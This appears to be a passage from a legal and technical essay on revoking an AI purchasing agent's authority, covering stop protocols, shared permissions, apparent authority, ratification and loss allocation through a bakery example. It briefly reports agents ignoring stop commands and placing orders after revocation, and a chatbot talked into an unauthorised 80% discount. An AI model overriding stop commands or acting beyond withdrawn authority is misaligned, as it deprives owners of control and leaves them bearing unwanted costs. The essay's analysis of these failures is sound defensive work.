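A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the test records in 44 ways and recomputed the digital fingerprints so that each altered record looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

The test suite is small, and Zhu and Wang wrote it for their own design. The acts in the tests were harmless entries in a file on one computer, and no real supplier, bank, MCP server or A2A service took part. Zhu and Wang prove mathematically that the protocol never reports a false stop, but the proof assumes that the list of systems is complete and that every act passes through a barrier. One forgotten ordering website would break that assumption. The protocol also does not reverse orders that a supplier accepted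 before its barrier went up.

A small bakery is unlikely to persuade three flour suppliers to install any of this. But the owner can get much of the benefit by phoning each supplier and asking it to refuse the agent's orders from now on and to list those it has already accepted. The owner can also treat silence as "unknown" without any new software.

### Agents that someone else also authorised

Stopping everything connected to an agent can disrupt other people's work. Suppose the bakery and a café both authorise the same price-comparison agent, which uses another agent to book vans. If the bakery withdraws its permission, a simple system might cut off both agents, even though the café still wants them.

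Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for this case. They draw the permissions as a map, G, in which each link, e, is one party's permission to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid links connects it to a trusted starting point, such as an owner. Withdrawing a link should then remove the authority of these agents only:

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

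Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have authority before the withdrawal, and the subtracted set contains those that still have it afterwards. When the bakery withdraws, both agents remain connected through the café, so neither loses its authority. But if the café had never been involved, both would lose it, even if another company ran the van-booking agent. In that case, a system that cuts off only agents within its own company would fail to cut off the van-booking agent.

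When two parties withdraw permission at the same time, the system has to remove both links before it works out who has lost authority. Suppose the bakery and the café both withdraw at noon. If the system considers each withdrawal alone, the other business's permission keeps the agents going, and the system revokes nothing.

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. Their method kept the agent running in all 320 cases where the simple system would have cut off a shared agent that still had another valid permission. The 500 runs came from 25 set-ups repeated 20 times each, so the 320 cases cover far fewer distinct situations. Any method that correctly applied the rule that one valid permission is enough would also have kept these agents running. The result shows that the problem arises in working software and that a program can apply the rule. Liu and colleagues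 don't settle how every system would learn that a permission has been withdrawn. Their rule also would not suit two business partners who must both agree to a purchase.

Keeping a shared agent running does not authorize it to finish the bakery's work. Zhu and Wang would let an unfinished job continue only if someone else's current grant independently covers exactly that job and the system records the switch. The café's permission to compare prices would not cover a flour order for the bakery, so the agent should stop that order but keep serving the café.

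### A checklist for stopping the agent

If an agent is doing damage and ignores the stop command, the owner should shut down the computer it runs on, as Yue did, or suspend the agent through the developer's service. The owner should then continue from step 2.

1. Send the product's exact stop command as a message on its own. The sign that it has worked is a reply showing that no task failed to stop, followed by a log with no new actions.
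2. Switch off every scheduled job and event trigger. The job list should show them as disabled, and the next scheduled time should pass without a run.
3. Ask each supplier to refuse the agent's orders and to list those it has already accepted. Each should confirm in writing the time from which it will refuse them.
4. Cancel queued orders, retries and reservations one by one, and keep their reference numbers. The system that holds each item should show a final result, such as "cancelled" or "delivered". An acknowledgement of the request is not enough.
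5. Revoke every credential, including any that the agent created, and block renewals. A harmless request with the old token, such as one to view a price list, should fail on the supplier's own website.
6. Stop the sub-agents and background programs that are working for the bakery, including those at other companies. Each company's task list should show no unfinished work for the bakery, though a shared agent may still be working for someone else.
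7. Shut down the agent's main program if nobody else needs it. It should refuse new connections and remain off after the computer restarts.
8. Wait until the last token has expired and the last known queued item would have left, which in the bakery's case is just after 11:00. Then check the suppliers' order lists and the bank account. Neither should show an order from the agent that a supplier accepted after the time it confirmed in step 3. If any sign in this list is missing, the owner should treat the agent's status as unknown and ask the suppliers to keep refusing its orders.

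## Third parties who relied on the agent after its authority ended

A flour supplier does not see the bakery owner's message withdrawing the agent's authority, so it may keep filling orders in good faith. Section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement protects the supplier by providing that ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

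Higgins gives an example in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*. A collector asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a table at an auction, and writes to tell the auctioneers. The day before the sale, the collector buys a similar table for £50 and calls off the bid. The friend goes anyway and gets the table for £40, thinking the collector will be pleased. The friend no longer had authority to bid, but the collector must pay because nobody told the auctioneers that the authority had been withdrawn.

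The bakery's 10:30 order raises the same problem. The owner had revoked the agent's authority at 10:05, but the agent's token still worked on the first supplier's website, and the agent used it to order $2,000 of flour.

### What the supplier must show

The supplier, like the stallholder who sold the restaurant manager lobster, must show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority because of something the owner said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) illustrates the limits of this rule with a petrol station. The owner, Richard, tells a customer, "Paul can help you with anything you need." If Paul, his employee, then sells her the station, Richard probably doesn't have to honour the sale, because no reasonable customer would think a shop attendant could sell it. If a stranger buys the station's uniform online and sells air fresheners while wearing it, Richard owes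 nothing, because he did nothing to cause the customer's belief.

If an AI agent emails a fourth supplier that has never dealt with the bakery's owner and says it buys for the bakery, the supplier has only the agent's word, however convincing the email is. But an owner can create an appearance of authority that continues after the agent's job ends. Commercial Division Blog (2014) reports a New York case in which a company's former president signed a contract to sell its land. The company had to complete the sale because it had itself created the former president's apparent authority.

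Lawyers disagree about whether the supplier must also have lost something by relying on its belief. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Apparent Agency*, requires a loss, but the Restatement's definition of apparent authority does not. The disagreement stems from an old dispute over whether apparent authority is a form of estoppel, the rule that prevents people from denying something they led others to act on. In *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, Barnes and Oldham trace the doctrine through 18th- and 19th-century English law and conclude that it arose separately from estoppel, as judges began to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the principal.

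The dispute matters if the owner discovers the order quickly. Suppose the supplier's website accepts the order at 10:30 and the owner phones at 10:40, before anyone has started preparing it. On Barnes and Oldham's view, the bakery already has a contract. If the supplier instead has to prove a loss, it probably has no claim, because it lost nothing in those ten minutes.

Section 2.05 of the Restatement is a separate rule of estoppel for cases where the principal made no manifestation. A person is liable if they carelessly or intentionally caused a third party's mistaken belief, or knew about it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have had good reason to act on the belief and have changed its position to its detriment.

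Suppose the fourth supplier emails the bakery to confirm that "your purchasing assistant" has opened an account. The owner reads the message and does nothing, and the supplier delivers $1,800 of flour. The owner never presented the agent as authorised, but knew what the supplier believed and could have corrected it with a one-line reply. If the agent filed the message away before the owner saw it, the supplier would have to argue that the owner had been careless, or that an email to the bakery counted as notice to the owner.

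### Telling the people who dealt with the agent

Older cases divide third parties by whether they have dealt with the agent. According to Williston's *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, a principal must directly notify everyone who has. Public notice is enough for people who have only heard of the agency, because the principal cannot identify them all.

A leading case on past customers, *Claflin v. Lenheim* (1876), has facts much like the bakery's. For several years, a merchant's brother ran a store for him in Meadville, Pennsylvania, and bought stock on the merchant's credit from the same sellers. In July 1867 the store burned down, and the merchant, by his own account, ended his brother's authority. The sellers had to sue to collect their last bill of more than $8,000. The merchant paid it and then bought nothing from them until October 1869, when he began ordering for another store. In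 November and December, his brother placed new orders for Meadville in the merchant's name, and the sellers filled them.

The trial judge told the jury to reject the claim if the circumstances should have prompted the sellers to ask whether the brother still had authority. New York's highest court ordered a new trial. The sellers knew about the fire, but a fire does not show that a merchant has given up a business, and the quarrel over the bill explained the two-year gap. The jury should have considered only whether the sellers actually had notice of the revocation. The court wrote that telling them was "an act easily performed" and that any loss from not telling them was the merchant's own fault.

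Section 3.11 applies the test of reasonable belief to everyone, with no special rule for past customers, so a modern court might give more weight to a fire and a two-year silence. But a history of paid invoices is strong evidence that the customer's belief was reasonable. In *Sherman, Taff and Bangert, P.C. v. Clark Equipment Company*, a Missouri court applied the older rule to a company whose litigation manager had left. A lawyer who had worked with the manager on several of the company's cases could hold the company to their later dealings, because it had never told the lawyer that the manager had left.

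In *Insurance Company v. McCain* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an insurer could not rely on its agent's resignation, or on limits to the agent's authority, unless someone had told the customer about them. The customer had paid the second premium on a $5,000 life insurance policy through the insurer's local agent in December 1869. The insurer later argued that the agent had already resigned and that its rules required a special receipt. The insurer had also received an account showing the payment, but did not object until the insured man had died. The Court treated that silence as acceptance, so an owner who finds an unwanted order on a statement should object immediately.

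A public announcement won't protect the bakery against its regular suppliers. In *Union Bank & Trust Co*, the court held that a newspaper notice was not enough for people who had dealt with a company through a former officer, and a post on the bakery's website would not be enough either. But the owner does not always have to prove that the supplier read a notice. In *38 Conn. 197*, a Connecticut court accepted in 1871 that a revocation can also affect outsiders once the principal "has done his full duty" to make it known. An owner who emails the address the supplier uses for orders has a good argument that the revocation applies to that supplier, even if nobody there opens the message.

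### When the principal cannot warn anyone

A principal who loses mental capacity may be unable to tell suppliers that the agent's authority has ended. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), which Higgins analyses in detail, a husband had led a tradesman to believe that his wife could order goods on his credit. He became mentally ill, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes without paying for them. When he recovered, the tradesman sued him and won. A butcher brought a similar claim, *Swift v Nunn*, for meat delivered during the same illness.

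The three judges of the English Court of Appeal gave different reasons for holding the husband liable. Brett thought the husband's illness had ended his wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should fall on the one whose representation caused it. Bramwell thought her authority had continued, because only a more severe condition, dementia, would end it. Cotton did not decide whether it had ended, and held the husband liable for orders placed before the tradesman had notice of the illness. Cotton's approach is closest to section 3.11 and the easiest to apply, because a court does not have to diagnose the principal.

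*Yonge v Toynbee* (1910) supports the opposite view. A client became mentally incapable, and his solicitors, who did not know, continued to defend a lawsuit for him. The same court held that their authority had ended and ordered them to pay the other side's costs themselves. Higgins argues that judges caused much of the confusion by using "authority" to mean both the principal's permission and the agent's power to bind the principal to outsiders. The *Yonge* approach works badly for AI agents because the software has no money to compensate the supplier.

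The American rule in section 3.08 applies the same test to third parties as to agents. A supplier is protected until it has notice that the owner's loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the owner to lack capacity. If the bakery's owner is in a coma and the supplier has heard only that the owner is "in hospital", it can deliver the usual flour and charge for it.

The law used to be harsher to third parties when a principal died. Williston cites many decisions holding that the death ended the agent's power immediately, even if neither the agent nor the third party knew of it. Several courts rejected this rule as unfair. The Restatement protects a third party until it has notice of the death.

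### What a supplier can point to when the agent is software

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a user's settings and permission toggles can be evidence of an AI agent's actual authority. They rarely help a supplier prove apparent authority, because the supplier never sees them and must rely on something the user showed to the outside world.

The clearest example is an introduction by email, which closely resembles the letter in *Florentino Rallos et al. vs. Teodoro R. Yangco* (1911), a case from the Philippines. Yangco, a Manila merchant, wrote to customers introducing Collantes as his agent and included a specimen of Collantes's signature. He later ended the relationship without telling them. One customer then sent Collantes 218 bundles of tobacco. Collantes sold them and apparently kept the 1,537.08 pesos left after expenses. The court made Yangco pay, because someone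 who invites customers to deal with an agent has a duty to tell them when the agency ends. A bakery owner who writes to three suppliers that "my purchasing assistant will order from this address" has sent much the same letter. It should not matter whether the assistant is software, since the bakery has still told suppliers which orders it will honour.

A connected account is weaker evidence. An owner who opens a supplier account and links the agent to it has shown that orders from that login come from the bakery. But the supplier may not know that an agent exists, and Mik objects to applying apparent authority to software at all for this reason. In that case the supplier can rely on the contract rules that treat a program's orders as its user's.

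With a signed mandate, such as those in Google's payment protocol, the supplier can see the owner's terms. These help the supplier if the order fits them, but they also limit what it can reasonably believe about the agent's authority. It cannot rely on a mandate that has expired. But if the owner revokes the mandate early, the supplier's copy still looks valid, as Yangco's letter did after he dismissed Collantes, so the owner still has to notify the supplier.

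Businesses also use AI agents to deal with customers, in which case the third party is the buyer. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that a business creates apparent authority when it puts its brand on a chat window and gives the chatbot an official role. Her main example comes from a February 2026 Reddit post. A customer of a small British company spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer an 80% discount, then placed an order for more than £8,000. The company's system rejected the discount code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

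The chat window may well have been a manifestation of authority, but the customer's belief in that authority was hardly reasonable after an hour of haggling and a rejected code. Hinojosa would also give little weight to standard disclaimers, which seems right for a sentence buried in the terms of service. A clear notice beside the window that only the checkout can set prices deserves more weight, because the customer sees it before relying on the chatbot.

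### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later chatbot cases

Courts have decided the best-known chatbot disputes without using agency law. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt took the trip and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

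The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

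The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a careless statement and did not rule on agency. It did not consider whether Air Canada had presented the chatbot as able to grant discounts, or whether the chatbot had made a contract for the airline. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. That defence would not defeat a claim based on apparent authority, because a principal can be liable on that basis without having been careless.

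Sookman also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI. National's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* doubts that a small claims court will set the rules for companies' liability for AI. A supplier trying to enforce an order has a better precedent in a 1972 decision, quoted by Sookman, in which a US federal appeals court held an insurance company to a renewal made by its computer.

A German court went further than the Canadian tribunal by holding a business liable for its chatbot's false statements whether or not the business had been careless. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery business whose chatbot had said that its two doctors held specialist titles they did not have. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as part of the business, not as a "third party", and that training it only on accurate data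 would not have been a defence. The judgment, which was not yet final in June, rests on unfair competition law. A consumer organisation had sued to stop the false claims, and no customer was trying to enforce a promise. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States at that time.

A court in Hangzhou, China, reached the opposite result in a dispute over a chatbot's promise of money. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the court reasoned that AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the chatbot's output was not a binding offer from the company that provided it. The company had also warned users that the chatbot could be wrong. That warning would have been a narrower ground for the decision, because it makes relying on such a promise less reasonable.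 The court's broader reasoning would be a poor rule for purchasing agents. Read literally, it would let the bakery refuse to be bound by any order its software placed, even one the owner wanted, which American law on electronic contracts does not allow.

### Statutes that depend on notice

Some statutes replace the test of reasonable belief with a more precise one. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, protects consumers against transfers that somebody else makes without authority. BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* reproduces an exception under which a transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access to the account does not count as unauthorised unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Until then, the consumer is liable even for transfers that exceed the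 permission given. After the consumer tells the bank, eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what the consumer can owe.

The definition in the text published by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, covers "a card, code, or other means of access", which seems broad enough to include a token given to an AI agent. It is less clear how the exception applies to software, because the exception refers to a "person" who received the token. If the agent's developer holds the token, the developer may be that person, and the consumer can end the exposure by telling the bank to stop. If the software runs on the consumer's own computer and is only a tool, the consumer may count as having made the transfer personally. The transfer might then fall outside this protection even after the consumer had told the bank to stop. Regulation E does not protect the bakery in either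 case, because its account is not a consumer's.

The Uniform Commercial Code has a rule for bank customers who die or lose capacity. Under Massachusetts's version, the Legislature's *Section 4-405*, a bank may continue to pay until it knows of the death, or of a court's finding of incapacity, and has had a "reasonable opportunity to act on it". The Code's rule on notices to organisations also allows time to act. Even if the bank knows of the death, it may for ten days afterwards pay cheques written on or before the date of death, unless someone claiming an interest in the account orders it to stop. This lets a bank honour the last wage cheques a baker wrote before dying.

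The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, gives outsiders the strongest protection. Someone who accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith can rely on it unless they actually know that it has ended. A business is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. If the bakery owner's sister orders flour under such a power after the owner has cancelled the power, a sales clerk who has not heard about the cancellation can accept the order, even if the owner told the clerk's colleague by phone. The supplier might lose the same case under section 3.11, because it could have passed the message on. The Act would not cover an order that the bakery's software placed under its own grant of authority, because software cannot hold a power of attorney.

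### A live register of agents' authority

None of these rules requires a third party to look up an agent's status before dealing with it. A reader's comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional proposes that anyone who deals with an AI agent run a "handshake" to check its identity and authority. One way to do this would be a live register. Owners would record each agent's authority and any withdrawal, and suppliers would check the register before accepting an order, much as a shop gets a bank's approval before accepting a card payment.

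At the bakery, the owner would have made one entry in the register at 10:05. The first supplier's website would then have refused the 10:30 order, and the second supplier would have refused the queued order at 11:00. Nobody would have had to prove what a supplier believed, because the register would show the agent's status at any given second.

Compulsory checks would burden small traders most. Suppose a family-run mill receives 800 orders a week by phone and email, and each check takes a minute. The mill would spend more than 13 hours a week on checks, perhaps to catch two or three withdrawals a year. A large supplier could build the check into its website at almost no cost per order. The owner can protect themselves by phoning all three suppliers, which was the point of *Claflin*. Compulsory checks would shift this simple task from the owner to everyone who sells to them.

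Even a voluntary register could become compulsory in practice. Section 3.11 protects suppliers only if they reasonably believe the agent still has authority, and once most suppliers check the register, a court may find it unreasonable not to check. A mill that never agreed to join could then lose its claim because its larger competitors had joined. A fairer rule would treat a register entry as notice only to suppliers that had agreed to use the register. Everyone else would still be entitled to individual notice.

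The register will sometimes be down. Requiring suppliers to refuse every order during an outage could stop deliveries to thousands of bakeries, but letting them accept orders as usual would leave an owner who withdraws authority during that time unprotected by the register. Flour suppliers could easily accept orders provisionally and check again before loading the van, because an order accepted at 10:30 rarely leaves the warehouse at once. A seller of something that arrives instantly, such as a software licence, has no delay before delivery in which to check again. It could accept small orders if the agent's last recorded status was less than an hour old, and hold larger ones. A direct message from the owner should count whatever the register shows.

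If the supplier also uses an AI agent, the effort of checking is no longer much of an objection, because its software can consult the register for every order. But it is then unclear whose belief has to be reasonable. The best answer is to ask what a reasonable seller would have believed, just as a reasonable buyer stands in for the bakery's agent. If the owner's message has been in the supplier's inbox since 10:10, and the supplier's agent starts its 10:30 run without reading it, the supplier should be treated as having been told.

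An outage can also lead to duplicate orders when both sides use AI agents. The bakery's agent gets no confirmation, so it orders again at its next run, and the supplier's agent holds each order until the register comes back. If the bakery's agent runs every half hour, the supplier's agent could release eight orders for the same flour after a four-hour outage. If every repeat had the same order number as the original, the supplier's system could discard the copies.

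### The 10:30 order with and without a warning

Suppose the first supplier has sold flour to the bakery for 14 months. The owner introduced the agent by email when it was set up, and has paid every invoice. At 10:05 the owner revoked the token on a server run by a separate login company, but nobody told the supplier.

The owner must pay the $2,000. The supplier's belief that the agent still had authority is traceable to the introduction and to 14 months of payments, and it is reasonable because the order came through the usual account and was within the usual limit. Under the older cases, the supplier was also entitled to its own notice because it had dealt with the agent before. The owner's best argument is that the supplier chose a website that cannot detect a revoked token. That is not very persuasive, since the owner had 25 minutes to phone. The argument would be much stronger if the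 supplier ran the login server itself, because the owner's request at 10:05 would then have gone to the supplier's own computer, through the channel it provides for cancelling access. The supplier could then hardly claim that it had not been told.

Now suppose the owner phones the supplier's order desk at 10:10 and asks it to refuse anything from the agent. At 10:30, the website, which still recognises the token, automatically accepts the order. The owner does not owe the $2,000, because after the call the supplier could no longer reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The supplier also cannot rely on the rules that attribute a program's orders to its user, because a seller that knows its customer does not want an order cannot treat the order as the customer's agreement.

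Even if 20 minutes was too short for the supplier to change its website, someone could have removed the order from the day's list at any time before the van left. The supplier would have a better case if the owner had left the message with a delivery driver, or if the van had left a few minutes after the order came in. If the flour arrives anyway, the owner should send it back, because baking with it could count as accepting the order.

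## Deciding who bears the loss

Suppose the bakery's owner refuses the $2,000 of flour that the agent ordered at 10:30, and the first supplier sells it to another baker for $1,400, leaving a $600 loss. If the order binds the owner, the supplier can generally claim the $600 from the owner, plus the cost of arranging the second sale. If it does not, the supplier has to either absorb the loss or find someone else to sue.

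Under agency law, a court first decides whether the contract binds the principal, then whether the party that lost money can recover it from the agent. The first step works reasonably well for software, but the second doesn't, because software can't be sued.

### Who can recover from whom

| Authority for the order | Does the order bind the owner? | If a human buyer placed it | If an AI agent placed it |
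|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Yes | The owner pays and cannot claim that the buyer exceeded their authority | The owner pays |
| Apparent only | Yes | The owner pays and can claim the loss from the buyer | The owner pays and has no agent to claim from |
| Neither | No | The supplier can claim its loss from the buyer, unless it knew the buyer had no authority | The supplier has no agent to claim from |
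| Neither at first, but the owner later ratifies the order | Yes | The owner pays, and the supplier has no claim against the buyer | The owner pays |

An order that binds the owner also binds the supplier. If flour becomes scarce at noon, the supplier cannot cancel the 10:30 order on the grounds that the agent had only apparent authority.

These results follow from agency law alone. Contract rules that attribute a program's orders to its user may bind the owner even when the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. Exceptions apply, such as for orders the supplier should have known the owner would not expect.

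Courts have sometimes reached a similar result for human agents. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) recounts the English case of *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892). A man named Humble transferred his beer-house to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager, with his own name still over the door. The brewers forbade him to buy anything except bottled ales and mineral waters, but he bought cigars and Bovril from a seller who gave him credit personally. The brewers had to pay, even though Humble had no actual authority to buy these goods and no apparent authority, since the brewers had not presented him as their agent.

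Section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement keeps a version of this rule. A hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected. The bakery's case is different because a supplier that receives orders through the bakery's account knows who its customer is. But a spending limit that only the software can read looks much like the brewers' private list.

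### Keeping the flour or saying nothing

According to Ham, in *breach of warranty of authority*, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act by stating assent or by conduct from which people can reasonably assume consent. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start.

Suppose the owner phones the supplier at 10:10 and tells it to refuse the agent's orders, but the flour arrives the next morning anyway. The owner could send it back and pay nothing. If the owner instead bakes with it, knowing how the order came about, the bakery owes the full $2,000. Contract law would probably require the same payment without any theory of agency, because a buyer who uses delivered goods as their own has accepted them.

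The owner has to know the important facts to ratify an order. If a night baker who has not heard about the revocation empties ten sacks of flour into the mixer, the owner has not ratified the order, although the bakery will have to pay for the flour it used. Once the owner learns what happened, they can ratify the order, but under section 4.07 a principal cannot ratify part of a single transaction and reject the rest.

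Silence can also amount to ratification. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, warns that unauthorised acts may bind a company that leaves them "unchallenged". The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would have objected by then. An owner who finds the order on Wednesday should write to the supplier that day, quoting the order number, to refuse the order and ask for the flour to be collected. An owner who kept the sacks in the storeroom for three weeks without objecting would find the silence hard to explain.

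An always-running agent can make it look as though the owner has accepted an order that no person has seen, for example by thanking the supplier for the delivery, updating the stock record and scheduling the payment. These acts should not ratify the order, because an agent cannot approve its own unauthorised act. Courts should require that a person knew about the order, because if they treated everything in the software's log as the owner's knowledge, they could find ratification almost automatically. But a supplier can fairly point out that the customer took delivery and paid, and the owner's claim of ignorance gets weaker with every bank statement that shows the payment.

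An owner cannot wait to see if the price of flour rises before deciding whether to ratify the purchase. Under section 4.05, the supplier can withdraw at any time before ratification. Ham lists further limits, including one that protects a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. For example, if the owner keeps the flour because returning it would cost more, a human buyer who exceeded their authority cannot use that decision as a defence.

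### What a human buyer would owe

Section 8.09 requires a legal agent to act only within actual authority. An agent who breaks that duty must generally compensate the principal. If the bakery had employed a human buyer who read the owner's 10:05 message and ordered at 10:30 anyway, the owner would pay the supplier $600 and could claim it back from the buyer. A buyer who had no notice of the revocation would still have had actual authority and would owe nothing.

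Under section 6.10, someone who claims to make a contract for another person gives the third party an implied warranty of authority, which is an unstated promise that they have the power to make that contract. If the promise is false, the agent owes the third party its losses, including expected profit. Ham writes in *agent liability to third party* that this liability is separate from the contract, and that the third party need not prove it relied on the promise. The agent is not liable if it gave notice that it was making no such promise, or if the third party knew that the agent lacked authority. If the agent had apparent authority, it had the power to bind the principal, so the third party can hold the principal to the contract instead.

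The rule goes back to *Collen v Wright* (1857). Wright, a land agent, agreed on a landowner's behalf to lease a farm to Collen for twelve and a half years. He honestly but mistakenly believed he had authority to grant a lease that long. Collen sued the landowner and lost, then sued Wright's estate and won. The English court held that an agent's honesty did not excuse a false promise that he had authority.

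*Yonge v Toynbee* (1910) extended this to authority that had ended without the agent's knowledge. The solicitors kept acting after their client lost capacity, and in doing so kept promising that they had authority to act for him, so they had to pay the other side's costs. An earlier court had excused a widow who bought meat on credit before she learned that her husband had died overseas. The judges in *Yonge* held that *Collen* had displaced that decision.

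The solicitors would probably fare better under American law. Under section 3.08, they would still have had authority because they had no notice of the client's incapacity, so their promise that they had authority would have been true. In the United States, the warranty matters more when an agent never had authority or misread its limits. Singapore Law Watch describes the same kind of liability in Singapore for agents who act outside their actual authority.

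An AI agent can pay neither the principal nor the third party. Venable's analysis contrasts a human agent with software that offers "no independent legal actor to absorb or share liability". This difference may matter less in practice than it seems. Rasmusen sets aside cases in which the agent can pay, because an agent is usually too poor, has fled, or has put their assets out of reach. A bakery's human buyer could perhaps pay $600, but could not pay the price of a warehouse.

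The threat of a claim also makes a human buyer careful before placing an order, but it doesn't deter software, which has no savings to lose. In a larger bakery, a purchasing manager might have set up the agent, and the company could claim from that manager if they had raised the spending limit against instructions. If the owner set up the agent, there is no such manager to claim from.

### Two principles for placing the loss

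Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues that nearly all of agency law follows from one principle: a principal who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice, and in return keeps the benefits. Dalley describes agency as a "technology" that lets one person do more than they could alone. The law then returns the consequences to the person who would have faced them without an agent. The argument applies with little change when the agent is software.

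Foreseeability limits the losses a principal has to bear. An unauthorised contract is foreseeable if an outsider would be likely to make that kind of contract with someone in the agent's job. One more order of flour from a regular supplier is foreseeable, but a ten-year lease on a warehouse is not.

One argument for making the owner bear the loss is that appointing an agent changes who deals with the outside world, and the law has to adjust for this whatever happens later. On this view, the owner is responsible for using an agent at all, not for choosing a bad one, and so could not avoid the loss by proving that the product had excellent reviews. The argument applies even when a slow website or a software fault is a much nearer cause of the loss than setting up the agent. Dalley accepts that the appointment looks more like a background condition than an act that causes harm.

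The argument that the owner should bear the loss because the owner benefits is less convincing, since others benefit too. The developer earns a subscription from the bakery's agent, and the supplier gets orders without employing someone to answer the phone. Rasmusen observes that an agent lowers the cost of dealing for both sides, so asking who benefits is the wrong way to decide whose agent somebody is. It is also the wrong way to decide who should pay. Dalley's stronger argument is that the owner made the choice and set the terms.

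Rasmusen's own principle is to place the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. The principal values the goods at Vp, and the third party can supply them for Vt. Using the agent costs ca. The principal spends cp on care and the third party spends ct. The chance of a mistaken order, f, falls as either spends more, and a mistake costs X. The total gain from the deal is:

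Vp − Vt − f(cp, ct)X − ca − cp − ct

A good rule leads each side to take precautions that save more than they cost. Suppose a call to the supplier takes $5 of the owner's time and reduces the chance of a $600 loss from 50% to 5%, saving $270 on average. The supplier might achieve the same by phoning the bakery to confirm every order, but with 100 orders a year that would cost $500 to guard against a single revocation. The owner can therefore prevent the loss more cheaply before the call, but afterward the supplier can, because it only has to take one order off a list.

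No simple rule gives both the owner and the supplier the right incentive to be careful. The supplier has little reason to question a strange order if mistaken orders always bind the owner, and the owner has little reason to supervise the agent if they never do. Splitting the loss equally gives each side too little reason to be careful. Rasmusen, drawing on work by the economist Bengt Holmström, explains that a sharing rule can work only if it either takes account of how careful each party was or punishes both. Section 3.11 takes some account of care, since a supplier loses its protection once it can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

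For the 10:30 order, both principles put the loss on the owner rather than on a supplier that nobody warned. If the developer is at fault, Dalley's principle explains why the supplier should not have to chase a software company it has never heard of, but it gives little help in deciding whether the owner should then get the money back. Rasmusen's principle is better suited to that second dispute. A sensible arrangement would have the owner pay the supplier and then recover the money from whoever could have stopped the order at the lowest cost. Existing law secures the supplier's payment more reliably than the owner's recovery.

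### Who could take the agent's place

The deployer is the natural first choice to bear the loss, because it can set limits, choose the suppliers and warn them, and a court can locate it. But the deployer cannot inspect or repair the software.

The developer can protect every customer by repairing a faulty stop command once, and it usually has more money and better records than a customer such as a bakery. But it knows much less about the bakery than the bakery does. If developers had to pay for every unwanted order, they would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, and their agents would probably ask for approval so often that people would stop reading the requests.

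Under developers' terms of service, the customer usually bears the loss. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, offered its services "as is" and capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Business customers also had to compensate OpenAI for certain claims by third parties. OpenClaw is free under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that disclaims all warranties and liability.

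Such terms do not bind everyone. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also closely examine a disclaimer from a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. The flour supplier never agreed to the developer's terms either, so they would not limit any claim it might have.

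A platform, such as a login service or a payment company, can stop an order that has to pass through it. If the platform has accepted a revocation and still lets the agent through, it is as good a candidate as the developer to bear the loss. If nobody has told it about the revocation, the agent looks like an ordinary customer with a valid password. The same is true for the third party until it is warned, after which it has little excuse.

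An insurer can pay the loss before anyone decides whose fault it was, and it usually takes over the policyholder's claims against others, though those claims remain subject to the same terms of service. Ordinary policies fit AI agents badly. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to outsiders, not the policyholder's own loss on unwanted flour. Insurance against dishonest staff usually defines an employee as a natural person. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A $600 loss would probably fall below the excess anyway. Insurance makes more sense for rare, large losses, and insurers might prevent some of these by refusing to cover agents without an expiry date or an enforced spending limit.

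### Harm outside a contract

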